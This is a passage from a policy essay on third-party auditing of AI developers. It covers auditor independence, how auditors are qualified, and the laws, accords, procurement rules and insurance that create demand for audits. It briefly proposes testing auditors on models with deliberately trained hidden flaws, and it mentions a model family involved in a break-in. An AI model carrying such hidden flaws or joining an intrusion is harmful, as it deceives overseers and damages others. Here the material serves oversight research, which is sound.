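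A ban on side services is the easiest remedy to introduce, and US law has banned many of them for financial auditors since 2002. Kalkar and colleagues would stop AI auditors from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. Auditors would lose that income. A consulting firm that could earn $1 million from auditing a developer and $5 million from advising it will choose to advise, which shrinks the pool of auditors. Applying the ban to each client separately limits this problem, because the firm can still audit one developer and advise another. But the ban wouldn't affect the $4 million in audit fees from the earlier calculation, so it can't replace a change in who chooses the auditor.

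Donors could also pay for audits, as they do for METR's work. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues instead that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work, as in more established industries. Donors might fund a few specialists to watch the frontier companies, but they are unlikely to pay for audits of every hospital's software. They also have their own interests. Gyges tries to trace some of METR's funding back to investors in Anthropic, but concedes that the crucial link is unproven.

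Changing who chooses and pays the auditor doesn't determine how much of the audit the public can read. Kalkar and colleagues would prohibit companies from suppressing findings, and would send the full results to the company, the oversight body and sometimes a regulator or court. The public would receive an assurance statement and anonymous, aggregate information. Even METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic gives the public more information, because it names the company and describes what is missing.

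## Qualification: how governments build a supply of competent auditors

An independent auditor may still be incompetent. If a public body assigns auditors at random and a third of them can't tell a careful test from a sloppy one, about a third of developers will get an unreliable audit. So a government that wants to rely on private auditors needs a way to keep out the incompetent ones, or at least help buyers recognise them.

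### Five ways to qualify an auditor

Governments and professional bodies mainly use five methods.

| Method | What the checker looks at | Who checks | What happens to an auditor that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Name, services and other basic information, usually not skill | A government office | It comes off the list |
| Professional certification | One person's knowledge and experience | A professional body | The person loses the title but can usually keep working |
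| Accreditation | Whether an organisation can do a named task competently and impartially | A national accreditation body | It loses the mark, and perhaps customers who insist on it |
| Designation | Whether an organisation meets the criteria for a particular official role | A government agency | It loses the role but can do other work |
| Licensing | Whether a person or firm is fit to do the work at all | A government agency or board | It has to stop |

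Suppose three engineers start a firm that audits AI summaries of patients' records, like those in the Texas case. To register, they might only have to fill in a form and pay a fee. To get certified, each of them would probably have to pass an exam, regardless of the firm's procedures. To accredit the firm, assessors would read its procedures and watch it carry out an audit. Designation would give the firm's audits some official status, but the firm could sell other audits without it. If the government required a licence, the firm couldn't sell any audits until it had one.

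A scheme's name is a poor guide to what it does. An Ohio bill would create a "license" that auditors could work without, so it is closer to a designation. California's new "registry", like a licence, will be compulsory for some audits, but it involves no test of skill. In Britain, "professional registration" usually does involve one.

### The UK roadmap

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) described four barriers to a good market for AI assurance. One is that buyers can't easily judge the quality of services. Some certificates in AI assurance exist, but none comes from an organisation with British accreditation, and by one estimate as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Another barrier is skills. Assurance firms need people who understand machine learning, law and governance, and they mostly train them in-house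 because the available courses are expensive or not practical enough. The other two barriers are that clients withhold information and firms have little incentive to invest in new methods.

To improve quality, the government considered certifying the people who do the work, certifying particular processes (such as a bias audit), and accrediting whole firms. It chose to start by certifying people.

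It argued against certifying processes because assurance firms combine methods differently for each client, and because a certificate might suggest experts agree on a method when they don't. Certification is also slow. Under the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of IT products, certification takes six months to a year on average, during which a leading AI lab might release three to six new models. It argued against accrediting firms because they offer very different services and there are still too few standards to judge them by.

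These are good reasons to wait, but they also apply to certifying people. An examiner can't easily test whether someone knows the right way to audit a model if nobody has agreed on what that is. The government partly concedes this, calling it premature to set up a regulated professional body immediately. Certifying people may still be the safest place to start, because knowledge of statistics or discrimination law goes out of date more slowly than a test procedure.

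A more serious weakness is that certificates for individuals do nothing about a firm's incentives, which were the main problem with Gujarat's pollution auditors.

### 524 firms, broadly counted

The roadmap estimates that in 2024 the British market had 524 companies, about 12,500 employees and £1.01 billion of gross value added (the value of what companies produce minus the cost of what they buy in). It projects that gross value added will reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to AI adoption come down, which would take growth of about 30% a year.

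The 524 companies show commercial interest in AI assurance, but they aren't evidence of a supply of independent auditors, because the government's definition of assurance includes checks that developers and users of AI do on their own systems, as well as tools for doing them. Only an estimated 161 of the companies are UK-based assurance firms, and the roadmap says that third-party providers make up a relatively small part of the market. It doesn't say how many could audit a frontier developer, but the number is almost certainly very small.

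### What Britain had delivered by late 2026

The government's promised consortium to prepare the new profession launched in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the consortium is meant to spend its first year writing a voluntary code of ethics, describing the skills that different roles require, and mapping the information that auditors need from clients. If it keeps to this schedule, it will finish around the middle of 2027. It can start on a certification scheme only after that, probably for auditors first.

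BCS, the professional body for IT, chairs the consortium. It had already called for AI assurance professionals to be registered, and it sells professional qualifications. It may well be right that the field needs such qualifications, but someone without a stake in the answer should check whether certified auditors find more problems than uncertified ones.

The government also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods and planned to take the first applications in spring 2026. The fund is much larger than the £500,000 or so the government spent on an earlier competition for bias audits, but it would pay for only about a dozen AAL-2 audits.

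Accreditation was already under way in the UK, where UKAS, the national accreditation service, was assessing companies that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. By September 2025 seven of them, including BSI, LRQA and Schellman, were close to accreditation, and another 12 had applied. As well as reviewing documents, UKAS assessors were watching certifiers at work in Britain, the United States, China and India.

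UKAS checks the certifier, and the certifier checks the AI company, each using different standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers any organisation that certifies management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems. A hospital can therefore have some confidence that an accredited certifier applied ISO/IEC 42001 properly. But since ISO/IEC 42001 concerns a company's procedures, these checks don't show that anyone involved can test a model.

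A different standard, ISO/IEC 17025, covers testing laboratories, which must show that their methods are suitable for the purpose. It is a much better fit for a firm that measures a model's refusal rates or hacking ability, but few AI tests have enough evidence behind them to meet it.

### California's two laws

California decided to settle who may audit AI before requiring audits, partly because its attempts to require them kept failing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists four recent bills, including the transparency law SB 53, that lost their audit requirements. As of July 2026, California had enacted none of these requirements. The committee quotes a letter in which the state's Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and asked for auditors with proper credentials who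 would face consequences for misconduct.

The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who may audit and how. That reading is a bit generous, since the same letter also opposed the bill to register auditors, and business groups may dislike compulsory audits for other reasons. But the new laws weaken the objection.

Governor Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, independence, and ability to assess risks and choose suitable methods. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and metrics. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, for instance over conflicts of interest, poor records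 or weak cybersecurity. An IVO may take money from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

Using an IVO is voluntary. Earlier versions of the bill were more ambitious. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), one version would have had the attorney general designate private certifiers and given certified developers some liability protection. A later version would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't know enough about every sector. The final law instead has working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

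IVOs must report to the agency and the legislature every year on their methods and on any changes to their governance or funding. But they don't have to report how many systems they assessed or how many failed, so an IVO could approve every client for five years and comply fully without the state noticing.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered" audit, one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that auditors register by disclosing information such as their certifications, the standards they use and why they think their methods are accurate. The state doesn't test whether any of this is good enough.

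Registered auditors must follow some useful rules. They can't audit their own work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the audited system at the client within the past 12 months. They must keep their evidence for ten years, and their reports must list whatever they couldn't examine. An earlier draft of the law also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for a year after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor could apply for a job with the client days after signing a favourable report.

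Enforcement depends on complaints, but few people are in a position to complain. The audit report goes to the client, who has no reason to object to an easy audit. That leaves the auditor's employees, whom the law protects from retaliation. Licensed accountants meet many of the requirements by following their profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. The board knows a lot about audit evidence and independence, but probably much less about language models.

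The registry may also be expensive. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors covered that through registration fees, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which would keep out most small firms. The legislature could avoid this by paying part of the cost.

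The agency should also clarify who needs to register. The ban applies to anyone who "conducts" a covered audit, not just those who sell one. Someone who only queries a product probably isn't assessing a company's internal controls, but a university group that studies a company's hiring system at a nonprofit's request might reasonably worry that it must register.

### Connecticut, Virginia and Ohio

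Connecticut will test IVOs in a pilot from October 2027 to March 2031. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs, which can cover personal injury, property damage, privacy and other harms. Participation is voluntary for developers, and those that are verified can use the verification as evidence in some private lawsuits.

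Under the act, each applicant proposes its own standards, although Kalkar and colleagues describe the pilot's standards as set by the state. The applicant names the risks it will check, defines an acceptable level for each, and chooses the metrics and targets. The department only approves or rejects the application. This lets the state compare several approaches before committing to one. But if one IVO accepts dangerous medical advice in 1 of 1,000 conversations and another in 1 of 100,000, a developer with a mediocre chatbot will choose the first. The department would have to refuse the lax applicant, which requires the expertise it hoped to get from IVOs.

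The act's best feature is that the department can revoke an IVO's approval if a model the IVO verified causes the kind of harm that verification was supposed to prevent, and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. IVOs must also share data with the department. The timetable is less sensible, because the department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, when the pilot will be 15 months old and the first IVOs may have verified only a few models.

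Virginia has so far only ordered a study. The original bill would have had a state agency license IVOs, according to VPAP (2026), a nonprofit that tracks Virginia politics. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) instead directs a legislative commission to study whether licensing is feasible, including whether metrics for the risks exist. The commission's report was due on 1 November 2026, and the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) allocated $25,000 for the work. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a licensing bill will follow in early 2027 if all goes as intended, but the commission could recommend against one.

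Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, would have the attorney general issue the voluntary licences. According to Kalkar and colleagues, applicants would have to be independent of the AI industry and have rigorous methods for the risks they choose to assess. The state could revoke a licence if the methods became obsolete, which is a good idea because AI tests can stop being informative within a year.

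Illinois has instead required audits before setting up a way to qualify auditors. Large frontier developers must be audited from 2028, and the auditors must be competent, but no agency in the state is responsible for deciding who is competent.

### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

Financial auditing had a similar problem. Until 2002, American accounting firms mostly reviewed each other. Around the time Enron collapsed, Deloitte reviewed Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, and gave it a clean report. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that the SEC supervises.

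Firms that audit listed companies must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees them mainly through inspections after they register. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and most others at least every three years. The inspectors select audits, read the files and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB can fine firms or ban them from auditing listed companies. If it criticises a firm's system of quality control, it keeps the criticism private if the firm fixes the problem within a year, which gives firms a strong reason to do so.

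The inspectors found that auditors had too little evidence in 46% of the audits reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the four largest firms, the rates were 26% and 20%. These rates don't apply to audits in general, because inspectors often choose riskier ones. Also, an auditor with too little evidence can still reach the right conclusion. But financial auditing has over a century of practice, detailed standards and compulsory exams, so it would be surprising if the first AI auditors did better.

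There is decent evidence that the inspections help. Some countries refused to let PCAOB inspectors in, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare foreign auditors who faced inspection with those who didn't. The first group reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls and warned more often that a client might go out of business.

The system has failed too. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 after its staff obtained secret lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and improved the files before the inspections. In 2024 the SEC shut down BF Borgers, a registered firm whose deficient audits and reviews affected more than 1,500 filings. Its staff had copied old paperwork and changed the dates, and investors could learn almost nothing about the firm's work from its registration.

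### Notified bodies and the PIP implants

The European Union relies on private organisations called "notified bodies" to check many products, including medical devices. National authorities designate these bodies. Before selling a riskier device, a manufacturer must choose a notified body and pay it to assess the device or the company's quality system.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. Around 300,000 women received them. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it announced every visit, and PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand. TÜV never examined the implants or PIP's business records, which could have shown that the company was buying far too little approved silicone. French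 government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusually many ruptures.

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to act on signs that something was wrong. So TÜV could follow the usual procedure and still miss a years-long fraud. A certificate for an AI management system has the same weakness if the certifier looks only at documents the company prepared for it.

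Europe then tightened the rules. Notified bodies all had to apply again for designation, and they now have to make unannounced visits and are reassessed every year by national authorities. The changes probably made them better, but also created a bottleneck. Roughly 80 notified bodies covered medical devices before the scandal, and only about 20 had approval under the new rules when the rules took effect in May 2021. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. The EU had to postpone its deadlines, in some cases to the end of 2028, so that hospitals wouldn't lose devices they relied on.

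### Inspecting finished audits

Andersen, BF Borgers and TÜV Rheinland all had the right credentials. The most important safeguard seems to be a competent reviewer who later examines the auditor's work without warning and can stop the auditor from working if the work is bad. The new American laws are fairly weak by this standard.

| Scheme | Check before entry | Check of finished work | Strongest sanction |
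|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB | Registration | Regular inspections of selected audits | Fines and bans |
| EU notified bodies for medical devices | Full assessment | Yearly reassessment, including samples of their work | Loss of designation |
| California, AB 1405 | Disclosure only | After a complaint | Removal and referral to the attorney general |
| California, SB 813 | Expertise and independence | None in the law itself | Loss of designation |
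| Connecticut pilot | Approval of the IVO's own standards | Annual report and shared data | Loss of approval |

California could fix this fairly cheaply, because AB 1405 already requires auditors to keep their files. If an auditor does 20 audits a year and does five of them badly, inspectors who read four of the files at random have about a 72% chance of picking at least one of the bad ones. Reading a file costs much less than repeating a $1 million audit. Reading files won't reveal a test result that the auditor invented skilfully, so inspectors should also rerun some tests occasionally.

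Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar system, in which an oversight body would review some audits chosen at random, some high-stakes audits and some that drew credible complaints. An auditor whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and serious or repeated failures would stop it from getting new work. But the body's inspectors would need about as much skill as the auditors and would have to come from the same small group of people.

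### How many people can audit a frontier developer?

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of competent auditors, but the group is clearly small. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI together have twelve people, and the EU AI Office's whole evaluation unit has 36. Kalkar and colleagues write that the group overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies and the evaluators those companies hire. They warn of a "monoculture" in which auditors and developers worry about the same risks and overlook the same problems.

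Auditing frontier developers wouldn't take an enormous number of people. If an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million, that might pay for four people for a year, so yearly audits of ten developers would take about 40 people. The federal proposals would require two audits a year, which would take about 80. AAL-3 audits would need more. A government could plausibly train this many people within a few years, especially if it drew on cybersecurity and biology. Staffing each team would be harder, because it needs several rare skills and developers can offer the same people much higher pay.

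Auditors also need expensive tools. According to the California Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR used about $400,000 in API credits to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI provided the credits for free, and the model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. AI can clearly let a small team investigate more, but a start-up would have struggled to pay for this work without free credits from a developer.

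Auditing the thousands of companies that only use AI requires far more people than frontier audits do, but less specialized skills. The British plan for a profession seems better suited to this work than to frontier audits, which depend more on a few good teams than on a common exam.

### Strict or loose entry?

If a government sets strict entry rules before experts agree on methods, it may entrench the firms that entered the market first. For example, if an agency required applicants to have audited two frontier developers, only a handful of organisations could qualify, and developers chose most of them. Newcomers couldn't gain the experience because they wouldn't be allowed to do the audits. The existing firms could then raise prices, and their preferred tests might become the official ones. The European bottleneck also shows that a shortage of approved checkers puts pressure on the government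 to relax its deadlines.

If the rules are so loose that almost anyone can issue a certificate, developers can look for the easiest auditor, and buyers who can't tell the difference won't pay extra for a careful one. In 2012, British reporters invented a hip implant with the same flaws as a recalled device and found a notified body willing to approve it. A worthless certificate can be worse than none, because a hospital that trusts it may skip its own checks.

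The American experience with accountants suggests that losing some firms can be worth it. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing listed companies after the 2002 reforms. These firms had generally done worse work than those that stayed, and their former clients got better audits from their successors. But many other accountants were available to take over. If strict rules removed three of the five firms that can audit a frontier developer, there might be nobody to replace them.

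A reasonable compromise is to be strict about auditors' security and conflicts of interest but flexible about their technical methods. An auditor that leaks a model's weights can't undo the damage, so a government should check its security thoroughly before it starts work. Financial conflicts of interest are fairly easy to define in advance, but technical methods aren't, so it makes more sense for a government to let auditors choose and justify their own methods, then inspect the results and tighten the rules as evidence accumulates. Kalkar and colleagues favour this gradual approach. They would also approve auditors only for particular kinds of work, so that a firm approved to assess AI tutors couldn't automatically test models' hacking ability. Narrow approvals make it easier for small specialist firms to enter the market.

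A government can also test auditors directly, even if experts disagree about methods. Forensic laboratories already take such tests, in which they analyse samples whose contents the organiser knows. The samples are sometimes mixed in with real cases so that staff can't make a special effort. For AI, a public institute could take ten models, train hidden flaws into some of them, and ask each applicant which ones are flawed. If half were flawed, an applicant who guessed at random would have about a 1% chance of getting at least nine right. A new firm with an unusual method could prove itself this way without having worked for a frontier developer, and a famous firm that missed the flaws would have to explain why.

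Artificial flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so the institute would have to keep making new, harder flaws. The test also wouldn't show whether an auditor would notice that a developer had dropped 50 inconvenient results, or would dare to report it. Inspectors would still have to read the files to find that out.

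## Demand: mandates, procurement, insurance and legal protection

Competent auditors also need clients. Leading developers already work with some outside evaluators, but they probably buy less assurance than would be best for everyone else.

Developers buy too few audits mainly because they pay the whole cost and get only part of the benefit. Suppose an audit costs $1 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident by half a percentage point. It prevents $5 million of expected harm, so it is worth the money to society. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost sales, it expects to save only $500,000 and won't buy the audit. The audit may also delay a release while a rival launches, and it leaves a written record of flaws that a plaintiff could later obtain.

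A developer could recover the cost by charging more for a well-audited product, but only if customers can tell a careful audit from a careless one. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, argues that the market needs rules partly because careless auditors can undercut careful ones.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois is the first US state to require audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. California and New York only require developers to describe how they use third parties, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

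The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some companies to hire an outside auditor every year. It covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets these thresholds, whichever is later.

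The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it, reported on its new models and avoided misleading statements. The auditor must explain any material deviations in the report and assess the company's internal controls in detail, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework is adequate. If a developer commits in its framework to ten hours of testing for bioweapons knowledge and completes them, it can pass.

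Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Within these limits, the developer can choose and pay any auditor it likes, so this is still an auditee-pays arrangement. The auditor gets unredacted documents and anything else it reasonably needs, but the developer can require it to read the documents on site and can restrict the notes it takes.

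Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers*, objects that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist. The legislature allowed some time to create one. According to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, late amendments moved the date from 2027 to 2028 and clarified the auditor's qualifications, partly to address concerns from Anthropic.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy it has redacted, and send that copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. The drafters apparently expected the state to obtain one sometimes, because the law exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests.

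Only the attorney general can sue over a violation. The maximum penalty is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. A thorough audit can easily cost $1 million, so a developer that skipped its first audit might pay no more in fines than it saved, though the bad publicity would probably cost it more. The law sets no penalty for an auditor who does poor work.

### How New York City's audit law worked out

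New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

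The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover only tools that replace or outweigh human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer that posts nothing might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool doesn't count, or might be ignoring the law, and outsiders can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

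In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. Three quarters of the test calls that the auditors made to the city's helpline about hiring tools didn't reach the right department.

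Complaints were unlikely to work here because job applicants rarely know that a tool rejected them or whether anyone had audited it. The experience shows that a mandate with a vague scope and weak enforcement creates little visible demand for audits. Employers published too few audits to tell whether they reduce bias.

Illinois avoids the first of these problems fairly well. A company can't easily reinterpret its revenue or the computing power it used, and the attorney general has only a handful of developers to track. But someone in the state still has to read the reports and notice when they are inadequate.

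### Other mandates and proposals

The EU already expects outside evaluations of the most advanced models. Developers that sign the Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. To use the second exception, they must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the model's risks. This exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but the developer writes the call and could offer terms that no good evaluator would accept.

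American lawmakers have proposed several other mandates. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May, would add yearly verification to the RAISE Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. In California, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on 7 December, according to her office's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026).

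| Measure | Who faces checks | What the assessor examines | Who picks the assessor | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Compliance with transparency rules and the developer's own framework | Developer | Law; audits from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | The model's risks | Developer | In use; voluntary to sign |
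| New York S. 10373 | Large frontier developers under the RAISE Act | Compliance with the framework, redactions and public statements | Developer, but only from an accredited list after 2028 | Not law; went to committee in May |
| Great American AI Act | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Compliance, and whether the safeguards are adequate | Developer, from federally licensed IVOs | Discussion draft |
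| ASSURE Act | Frontier developers that spend over $100 million a year on frontier research and development | Catastrophic risk, from inside the company | State | Just introduced |

The New York bill would fix some of the gaps in Illinois's law quite cheaply. The verifier would check whether the developer's redactions were legitimate and whether its public statements contradicted the findings. The verifier would also publish its own summary, and the state could inspect the full report on request. But New York's two-year legislative term ends this month, so a senator would have to reintroduce the bill.

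The Great American AI Act draft would require much more of auditors. Twice a year, they would have to assess whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the draft defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that produces $20 billion of benefits a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe would pass, because its expected loss is $10 billion a year, although many people would call that risk reckless. No auditor could reliably measure the 1%. It would be more practical to have auditors judge whether particular safeguards work.

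The draft deals better with outdated audits. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the IVO would have seven days to tell the government, and the developer would then have seven days to respond. The government could also order an extra audit after an incident or to check another auditor's findings.

Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that nobody has formally introduced the draft, and that it would override state laws on AI model development for three years. If the override included Illinois's law, it could cancel the state's audits before federal ones began, because developers would have up to a year after enactment to hire their first IVO. The FRONTIER AI Act, another federal proposal that relies on IVOs, hasn't become law either. Any bill still pending when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

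Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants a legal mandate. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. The government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This is an outline for legislators, not a bill. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

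Audit fees alone would do little to keep out competitors. Two $1 million audits a year would cost a company at the $500 million threshold 0.4% of its revenue, and smaller companies would pay nothing. Waiting periods and blocked training runs could cost far more, though they would also slow Anthropic. Sacks's charge is more plausible as a warning about standards, since companies that already host evaluators will help decide what a normal audit looks like.

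The ASSURE Act is the only measure in the table under which the state rather than the developer would assign evaluators, which would remove much of the evaluators' incentive to be lenient. The $100 million threshold is also an improvement, because it would cover a lab that has raised billions from investors but has nothing to sell yet. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that the bill would also extend the state's rules to model development, requiring developers to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally. The bill's prospects are uncertain, since several earlier California bills lost their audit requirements before they passed.

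### The White House accord

The federal government has so far preferred a pledge to a mandate. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI company xAI signed a two-page accord. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should have internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses them, and a committee of independent directors that receives the reports.

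The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said of the companies, "They're really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

The September text had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. There is no deadline for the auditor to finish. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that there is also no penalty for missing a date.

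Oddly, companies have to hire an auditor a month before they need standards to be audited against. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a few days of work. The findings would go to its own board committee, and Mascellino mentions no duty to publish them.

The pledge could still do some good. Nvidia and the others now have to find an auditor within weeks, which no American law requires of them before 2028. Journalists and investors can easily ask in January whether the companies kept their promise. If a company falsely advertised that an independent auditor had approved its controls, a state could use ordinary consumer protection law against it, as Texas did in the hospital case.

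### Government contracts

Governments buy a lot of software and can refuse to buy products that nobody has checked. But the main US federal rules on buying AI have mostly required documents from vendors. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies that when they buy large language models, they must obtain an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users and a way for users to report problems. Contracts must also require the models to follow the administration's principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", but none of these requirements calls for an outside auditor.

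An earlier memo, from April 2025, sets stricter rules for "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about people's benefits. Agencies must test the system before they use it and write an impact assessment, and someone in the agency who didn't work on the system must review the assessment. This review is only a second-party check, so other buyers can't rely on it as they could on a published audit.

Federal purchasing has created demand for outside assessors in cybersecurity. Under the FedRAMP program, companies that sell cloud services to agencies generally need a security authorization, and accredited private firms do much of the testing. The vendor usually chooses and pays the assessor. AI companies that sell to agencies through the cloud may therefore have had a thorough outside assessment of their service's security, but this assessment does not cover the model's behavior.

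The Defense Department's experience suggests that rules requiring outside certification take a long time to introduce. After years of letting contractors assess their own cybersecurity, the department announced in 2019 that many would need outside certification. The contract rule took effect only in November 2025, and outside certification is to be phased in from November 2026. Tens of thousands of companies will need a certificate. A similar rule for AI models would affect far fewer developers, but the department at least had an established security standard to certify against.

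Smaller public buyers can act faster. A public hospital could require its vendor to have an outside auditor check the advertised error rate, and the contract could define which errors count as "severe".

### What insurers exclude and what they cover

Insurers could create demand for audits by charging audited companies less, but many have started excluding AI from their ordinary policies instead. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Under the broadest, a company's general liability policy does not cover bodily injury, property damage, or harms such as defamation arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion of almost any use of AI from several kinds of professional and management liability cover.

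An exclusion gives a company a reason to buy separate cover, and the insurers that sell such cover examine the AI system. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured developers against their AI performing worse than promised. In April 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla assesses a model before insuring it and may pay if performance later drops, for example if a chatbot's share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%.

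These policies suit errors that are frequent, measurable and not too expensive. An insurer can learn from a few hundred claims which tests predict losses, and then require those tests.

Insurance gives much weaker incentives for catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though another of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in damage at which an incident starts to count as catastrophic under American laws. An insurer that can lose at most $300 million has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion. It would still want to make the disaster less likely, but would pay for much less checking than the public would want.

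### Legal protection for verified developers

Legislators can also reward developers who pass an assessment by protecting them from some lawsuits. Axios' *Bill spotlight* describes the version that the nonprofit Fathom promoted in 2025. A company would volunteer to have an IVO certify that it meets a heightened standard of care in an area such as children's safety, and would get some legal protection in return. An early draft of California's SB 813 included this protection but stalled that year. The final law omits it, which may help explain why legislators passed the law "overwhelmingly", as Fathom put it in Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* (2026).

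The argument for liability protection has four premises:

1. Developers worry enough about lawsuits to pay for an assessment and improve their practices in return for protection.
2. An IVO can tell whether a developer is more careful than the industry standard.
3. The developer stays careful once it has the certificate.
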